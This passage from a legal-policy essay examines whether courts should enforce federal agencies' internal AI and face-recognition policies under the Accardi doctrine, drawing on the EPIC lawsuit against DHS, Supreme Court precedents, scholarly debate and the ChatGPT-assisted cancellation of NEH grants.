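EPIC and three women who had watched or recorded immigration agents at work filed the other suit on July 24, 2026, against DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin and others in the federal court in San Diego. They allege that DHS has a secret policy of collecting and keeping records on protesters and observers. Nicole Cleland of Minnesota says a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition" and that his body camera was on. Jacquelyn Ivey and Anna Walker say agents surrounded their cars and pointed phone cameras at their faces.

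All three then lost their membership in Global Entry, which speeds approved travelers through airport checks. Walker received her notice five days after her encounter. In April a reporter asked DHS about her case, and the department reinstated her the next day. Ivey is also back in the program, but Cleland had not been reinstated when the suit began.

Most of the eight counts rest on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the records that agencies may keep about individuals and, with some exceptions, forbids records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The directive matters most in the third count, where EPIC and the women argue that DHS acted arbitrarily when it withdrew the directive and the 2016 mobile app policy, because it neither acknowledged nor explained the change and did not consider its effect on privacy. They ask the court to cancel both withdrawals and reinstate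 the policies. In the sixth count, which challenges the alleged surveillance policy itself, they again object to unexplained departures from earlier policy. No count mentions *Accardi*. The suit was four months old at the end of November 2026, which is early for a case of this kind.

### Suing as if the directive were still in force

The plaintiffs in both suits allege that DHS rescinded the directive, and a rescinded directive cannot be breached. But the federal rules of procedure let a plaintiff plead inconsistent claims in the alternative. EPIC could have added a count alleging that if DHS never validly withdrew the directive, its agents violated it. This would have been a conventional Accardi claim, and it would have pressed the department to say whether the directive applies. In *Damus* the government insisted that the parole directive remained in force, which helped the asylum seekers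 win their injunction. By staying silent, DHS has so far avoided both making the same concession and having to defend a withdrawal.

A breach would be harder to prove than the list of safeguards suggests. The right to opt out did not extend to law enforcement, which probably covers most stops by immigration agents. The rule against acting on a match alone would help someone arrested because of a false match, but Gutierrez was already in handcuffs when agents scanned him, and the scan led them to believe him. A plaintiff who relied on the duties to test for bias and review each use would have the same difficulty showing prejudice as the farmer with the missing impact assessment.

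The three observers would do best to rely on the provision about people exercising constitutional rights, because it protects individuals, as the rules in *Vitarelli* did. The government could reply that "DHS does not use" describes the department's practice rather than giving its officers an order, much as the Supreme Court read the monitoring plan in *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*. EPIC calls the provision a mandate, which is the more natural reading, since a department has little reason to issue a directive merely to describe its practices.

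The women might have more trouble proving the facts. They would have to show that agents used face recognition or face capture on them solely because they were observing. Cleland reports that an agent mentioned face recognition, but an ordinary phone photograph might not qualify as face capture, which DHS defined as using technology to detect a face in an image or video and extract it.

The choice of court matters too. San Diego is in the Ninth Circuit, which refuses to enforce Social Security's HALLEX manual. But in *Alcaraz v. INS* (2004), a case about memoranda on deportation, the same court accepted that some internal policies can bind an agency, so an Accardi claim there would not be hopeless.

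### Attacking the withdrawal

If DHS did withdraw the directive, the main precedent is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). After years of tolerating isolated expletives on television, the Federal Communications Commission had decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but it must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons. It must explain itself in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Scalia added that an agency may not "depart from a prior policy *sub silentio*" (silently) or "simply disregard rules that are still on the books". The plaintiffs can therefore cite *Fox* whether DHS withdrew Directive 026-11 or the directive is still in force.

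The Court applied these principles to DHS in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The department had ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a program that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people brought to the country as children. DHS had created the program by memorandum and had stated that it conferred no substantive right. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the department had ended the program unlawfully because the acting secretary had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits, or weighed how far people had come to depend on the program. Roberts refused to consider the fuller reasons that her successor gave nine months later. He also held that the disclaimer did not automatically rule out reliance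 on the program.

*Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) favors the government. The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010 without inviting public comment. The D.C. Circuit required comment before an agency could abandon a settled interpretation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that an agency that may issue an interpretation without public comment may also change or repeal it that way. The APA exempts policy statements from comment in the same clause as interpretations, so the reasoning should also cover an internal directive. But the Court noted that an agency changing its interpretation must still satisfy *Fox*.

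EPIC's procedural counts rely on the Privacy Act, which requires an agency to publish a notice and take comments for 30 days before it puts a system of personal records to a new use. Congress imposed that duty directly, so it applies however DHS issued or withdrew its own policies. EPIC does not argue that DHS should have sought comment before dropping the directive, a claim that *Mortgage Bankers* would almost certainly defeat.

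The claim that DHS gave no reasons is stronger. Under *Regents*, the department's lawyers can rely only on the reasons it gave when it acted, so if it has no explanation from February 2025, they cannot supply one now. The claim would not fail just because protesters had not relied on the directive. Reliance raises the standard of explanation, but *Fox* requires an agency to acknowledge a change and justify it even if nobody relied on the old policy.

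The government's better defense is that the withdrawal was not a final agency action. People enrolled in the childhood arrivals program stood to lose work permits and other benefits, but Directive 026-11 gave nobody such benefits. DHS could argue that it had only changed its instructions to its own staff. EPIC answers that the directive limited the records agents could create about the public, so removing it changed people's rights. A judge who accepted the government's view would probably also reject an Accardi claim, since a policy without legal effect cannot bind the department even while it is in effect. The plaintiffs therefore must show that the directive had legal force, whether they allege that DHS violated it or challenge its withdrawal.

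DHS's silence makes this harder to resolve, because a court reviewing a withdrawal needs to know who decided on it and when. None of *Fox*, *Regents* and *Mortgage Bankers* involved a policy that an agency had dropped without issuing any document. The judge could order DHS to produce its internal record. If the record contained a signed rescission with reasons, the court would review them. If it contained nothing, the judge might treat the agents' conduct as proof of an unexplained change, which is unlawful under *Fox*, or might conclude that the directive had never lapsed. The second result would resemble *Accardi*, although the rule in that case was a regulation. Because the APA prescribes no formal steps for withdrawing guidance, a judge might also accept an unwritten decision as enough to end the directive, and then ask only whether that decision was reasonable.

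Even if the court restored the directive, DHS could withdraw it again under *Regents* by giving a few pages of reasons. Until it did, people whom agents scanned could try to enforce the directive. Restoring it would not by itself erase the records of the three women or return Cleland's travel privileges. For those remedies, they have to rely on the Privacy Act and the First Amendment.

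## The dispute over whether courts should enforce internal AI rules

Even if a court could hold Homeland Security to its face recognition directive, some scholars of administrative law think it should refuse. Haim (2024) applies this view to AI in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the Accardi doctrine should not cover the guidance that agencies write for their own staff, including guidance on algorithms.

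### Haim's argument

Haim treats many government algorithms as management tools. An unemployment office might use software to recommend decisions to its caseworkers, choose claims for audit or check finished work for mistakes. Whether the software helps depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as how much the caseworkers trust it and how easily they can overrule it. Haim thinks judges are poorly equipped to manage such details. The standard example is Social Security disability decisions. Lawsuits and reforms repeatedly failed to improve them, and the agency did more to fix them from within.

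On this view, an agency can either issue a rule that binds the public, which courts will also enforce against the agency, or write guidance, which neither the agency nor the public can enforce against the other. Guidance would then not count as "law to apply", meaning a standard that a court could use to review a decision Congress had left to the agency's discretion.

Haim's main reason is that agencies need the flexibility to change how their staff use an algorithm as they learn where it fails, and that is harder if a judge can hold them to their earlier rules. Haim also worries about what scholars call "crowding out", in which outside law displaces internal governance. If every limit an agency puts on its own staff creates grounds for a lawsuit, the agency has a reason to set fewer limits.

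This arrangement suits the agency better than the people its guidance affects. An instruction on how caseworkers should treat a fraud score doesn't formally bind claimants, yet it can determine which of them lose their benefits. The Bureau of Indian Affairs manual in *Ruiz* had that effect, and the Supreme Court did not treat it as a purely internal matter.

### Following a policy and following a score

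In Haim's main AI example, an agency's software rates someone as low-risk, and the staff investigate anyway. If the agency later takes that person to court, it will have to justify its action there, but Haim argues that no court should make it treat the person as low-risk just because the software did. Otherwise, people would demand that the agency follow or depart from the algorithm depending on whether the score favored them.

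That seems right, because a score is a prediction from whatever data the software had, and an investigator may have a tip that wasn't in the data. If courts enforced favorable scores, staff could correct only the scores that were too harsh. Enforcement would also give the software an authority that the agency never meant it to have.

But Haim conflates the question of whether an agency must follow its algorithm's recommendation with the question of whether it must follow its own AI policy. Suppose the same agency's written policy lets staff investigate a low-risk person only after a supervisor records a reason, and staff open an investigation when no supervisor has done so. The person might have trouble suing at this stage, because opening an investigation is not ordinarily a final agency action. If a court did enforce the policy, though, it would order only that a supervisor look at the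 file. The supervisor could then approve the investigation, and the court would not have decided anything about the person's risk.

The facts of *Accardi* also count against any duty to follow a score. Accardi objected that the Board had deferred to the Attorney General's list instead of using its own judgment. An official who approves whatever the software recommends, despite a policy requiring independent review, defers in a similar way. Enforcing that policy would protect the official's freedom to disagree with the algorithm, a freedom Haim also wants to protect.

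The objection that people invoke the algorithm selectively is weaker against enforcing policies. Applicants whose loans an untested system approved will not sue over the missing test, but the same is true of any procedural safeguard. Unlike enforcing a favorable score, enforcing a safeguard does not decide the outcome.

Haim's concern for flexibility applies better to AI rules, because an agency may have good reason to skip a safeguard in an emergency or to drop one that turns out to be useless. But an agency can usually amend guidance quickly and write exceptions into it. The Accardi doctrine only prevents it from leaving a rule in place and ignoring it. Haim focuses mostly on the discretion of frontline staff, whom an agency can discipline without a court. A court matters more when the agency's leadership ordered or tolerates the breach, as Accardi alleged of the Attorney General.

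### Internal law without courts

Haim builds on the work of law professors Metzger and Stack (2017), who argue that an agency's internal rules are a form of law. An agency's leaders use these rules to turn their decisions into instructions for its lowest-level employees, and the White House does the same across agencies through OMB. Metzger and Stack trace the idea to a committee that President Franklin Roosevelt appointed in 1936. The committee reported that central direction of officials would protect citizens from "narrow-minded and dictatorial bureaucratic interference".

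Metzger and Stack call internal agency rules law, but they mostly do not want courts to enforce them. Daly, in *Metzger and Stack on Internal Administrative Law*, quotes their objection that judicial enforcement "degrades" rules that create no rights enforceable in court, because it treats them as less than law. They accept that courts may check whether an internal rule is consistent with the governing statute and is not arbitrary. In a passage that Haim relies on, they resist treating the rule as "authorizing its own external enforcement against the agency".

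Columbia Law School's *Why 'Internal Administrative Law' is Law* gives the memoranda that created and rescinded the childhood arrivals program as examples of internal law. In *Regents* the Supreme Court reviewed whether the decision to end the program was valid, which Metzger and Stack allow. Their distinction would rule out an Accardi claim that officials had ignored the program's memorandum while it was in effect. It is hard to see why a person who depends on a policy should have a remedy when the agency repeals it improperly but none when the agency quietly disregards it.

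Internal law also mainly constrains lower-level officials. A supervisor can correct a caseworker, but the rules offer little protection when the agency's head loses interest in them. Metzger and Stack acknowledge that officials sometimes use internal rules to avoid outside constraints. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of their article suggests separating ordinary administration from policies that considerably affect third parties, which may need outside oversight. By that test, OMB's instruction to appoint a chief AI officer would remain an internal matter, but a limit on scanning strangers' faces might need outside oversight.

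### What the case for enforcing deadlines implies for AI

Mastrodimos argues for enforcement, although she writes about deadlines that agencies set for themselves in regulations. An agency both writes and applies rules, so it has a conflict of interest when a rule applies to itself. In her account, courts keep the agency from exempting itself. She would therefore base the Accardi doctrine on the separation of powers, even where no individual's rights are at stake.

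She also explains why an agency might want courts to enforce its own rules. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required coal plants to apply for approval of certain waste ponds and gave itself 60 days to decide on each application. The industry was unlikely to sue if the agency missed that deadline, but environmental groups would. The risk of those suits made the agency's threat to act more believable, which gave plant owners more reason to comply early. Economists call this a credible commitment. An agency that wants the public to accept its use of face recognition could benefit in the same way from limits that people can enforce.

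However, this argument does not extend easily to memoranda. Mastrodimos treats guidance as nonbinding by definition, and she sees an advantage in letting agencies choose between an enforceable deadline and a looser one, which is close to the choice Haim describes. Mastrodimos's point about conflicts of interest applies more widely, since an agency is as tempted to excuse itself from a directive as from a regulation.

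She also warns that enforcement can override voters' choices. In 2016 the Obama administration's EPA set landfill deadlines that fell during President Trump's first term. The new leadership missed them, and several states won an injunction enforcing the old policy even though voters had chosen a different one. An enforceable AI memorandum would carry less of this risk because a new administration can replace it within months, as OMB did in 2025.

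### Would agencies write weaker policies?

The most practical objection to enforcement is that agencies would respond by promising less. The *Caceres* majority had the same worry in 1979, and Haim repeats it without data. Haim cites a 2017 recommendation and a 2007 OMB bulletin in support, but both deal with how agencies may use guidance to bind their own employees, not how agencies react to being sued.

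The limited evidence is mixed. Most courts that have considered the self-imposed deadlines in Mastrodimos's study enforced them, and agencies have adopted such deadlines anyway. But she found only a handful of them, which is what one would expect if fear of lawsuits deterred agencies. Social Security has kept its HALLEX manual despite the Fifth Circuit's rulings. Homeland Security added the broad waiver power to its AI directive when neither of the face recognition suits had raised an Accardi claim, so agencies evidently weaken policies for other reasons as well.

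A better test would compare the wording of similar policies before and after a ruling such as *Damus*. Until someone does that, the worry is plausible but unproven. The disclaimers that agencies already attach to their policies suggest that their lawyers think about enforcement, and that agencies may respond to such rulings by adding more boilerplate and waiver clauses while leaving the safeguards themselves in place.

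Another consideration is how much a strong policy achieves when it is unenforceable. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares what two departments reported under M-24-10. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 AI uses, 145 of them affecting rights or safety. It had obtained extensions for almost all of these, but it described the risks of the others in detail. For a model that predicts suicide risk among veterans, it disclosed that performance was declining and that an update was under way. The Justice Department listed 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. It gave the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess, including the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, although a study the department had funded described risks with the technology.

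Both departments were subject to the same memorandum, and no court was enforcing it against either. If agencies treat demanding policies this way when no outsider can enforce them, court enforcement might be worth having even if it leads agencies to weaken those policies somewhat. However, the comparison covers only two departments, and a judge might have struggled to do much about an assessment that existed but was worthless.

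### The memoranda as "intermediate instruments"

Friedler and Selbst offer an explanation for why the memoranda leave agencies so much room. Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10. They describe M-24-10 and M-25-21 as "intermediate instruments", documents that turn broad principles into steps agencies can carry out. OMB had to cover both the Interior Department's software for spotting invasive bullfrogs and the model that estimates veterans' suicide risk. It could not write a separate policy for each of thousands of uses, and had no staff with expertise in all of them. So it mostly required procedures, such as testing and assessment, and let agencies decide their content.

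OMB's AI memoranda are awkward for a court to enforce. A judge can tell whether an impact assessment exists, but OMB deliberately let agencies decide what counts as adequate testing or appropriate mitigation. A plaintiff could challenge a skipped step more easily than a poorly performed one, which would give agencies a reason to complete the paperwork but little reason to do it well.

Friedler and Selbst describe Canada's different approach for comparison. Canadian officials answer a questionnaire about a planned system, and their answers produce a risk score that places it in one of four levels. Each level has set requirements, such as peer review, notice and human oversight, and departments must publish their assessments. A court could more easily check whether a department took the steps required for a system's level than judge whether an American agency's testing was adequate. But officials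 can lower the score by claiming mitigation measures, so this check would still depend heavily on honest answers.

Friedler and Selbst conclude that how well the memoranda work will depend on how willing each administration is to enforce its own rules. They look to civil society pressure and public attention, rather than the courts, to help keep administrations focused on enforcement.

### Regulations

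Agencies can avoid the dispute over guidance by putting their AI rules through notice and comment. Haim would require notice and comment for an algorithm that decides cases outright or strongly dictates what staff do, because such an algorithm functions as a binding rule. Haim would not require it if staff have a well-designed way to override the algorithm.

Social Security did something similar long before machine learning. It issued a regulation with a grid that directed hearing officers to a result in disability cases based on a few facts about the claimant. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Claimants could still present their own evidence and argue that the grid did not fit them. A modern model is harder to issue by regulation. The public cannot usefully comment on millions of numerical weights, and Haim calls a new round of comment for every revision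 "a death sentence". Mastrodimos cites an estimate that significant rules generally take one to two years from proposal to completion.

Courts would also struggle to tell which algorithms need notice and comment, because officials may come to follow a tool that the agency calls advisory. Haim cites an experiment in which warning people about an algorithm's limits did not change how much they relied on it. It would be simpler to put only the safeguards through notice and comment. A regulation that required an impact assessment before use would not need to describe any model, and the Accardi doctrine would clearly apply to it.

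### Review of the agency's reasons

Courts can also review whether an AI-assisted decision was arbitrary, without enforcing any AI policy. A 2026 ruling on humanities grants suggests what such a case might involve, though the plaintiffs won on other grounds. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that the chatbot flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be "inclusive", and gave little more than "#DEI" as its reason for flagging a study of the plastics industry.

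In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the plaintiffs argued, among other things, that canceling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) instead ruled for them under the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and because DOGE had no statutory authority to choose which grants to end. The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but she held that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results.

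None of the three grounds depended on an agency's AI policy, and Ascher's account does not mention one. The termination notices went out between April 1 and 3, the last days M-24-10 was in effect. The plaintiffs could arguably have claimed that the memorandum required an impact assessment because ChatGPT's sorting affected civil liberties. But they would have had to show that the memorandum was binding, which their constitutional and statutory claims did not require.

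The reasoning about responsibility should also apply in ordinary APA cases, since an official who adopts a chatbot's rationale has to defend it. But similar evidence may not be available. McMahon had depositions, emails and spreadsheets, whereas a court reviewing an agency's reasons usually sees only the record the agency compiled, which might not include the prompts.

Haim points out another weakness of case-by-case review. Only people whom an agency has refused, audited or detained have a reason to sue, so judges see the errors an algorithm makes against people but not the ones it makes in their favor, and a mistake in one case doesn't establish a pattern. Haim offers this as a reason to limit the courts' role. It also supports enforcing policies on testing, because court-ordered testing would check for every type of error without requiring the court to find the pattern itself.

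### The dossier and deference to audit

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes to give courts better evidence by requiring agencies to compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever they adopt an AI system for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would record what the system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails under stress and who is responsible for it. It would become part of the official record of any decision that relied on the system. Much of this resembles what OMB already asks for, but Caputo would give it a basis in statute, so that people could challenge a decision by pointing to a deficiency in the dossier, without having to prove that a memorandum binds the agency.

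Under Caputo's approach to updates, if retraining a disability model led it to rely on medical evidence where it had previously relied on work history, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. The agency would record minor adjustments only in a change log. If an update effectively rewrote the standard the agency was applying, the agency would have to follow the APA's existing process for amending a rule.

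Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier and had tested and monitored the system, and if independent auditors had verified the work. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed. Deference to audit would partly answer Haim's fear of weaker policies, because an agency that documented its safeguards thoroughly would be safer in court than one that did not.

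The independent check is essential, as the Justice Department's long column of "None" entries suggests. Caputo would draw auditors from the agencies themselves, the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and perhaps a central office in OMB. The President could still dismiss the inspectors general.

Caputo concedes that the proposal adds procedure to a government that already has too much of it. The proposal depends on auditors being able to reuse their tests across many systems and decisions, so that oversight costs less relative to what it covers. Caputo accepts that it fails if auditing costs rise in step with the models' complexity. Congress would also have to enact the proposal, whereas a plaintiff can bring an Accardi claim under existing law.
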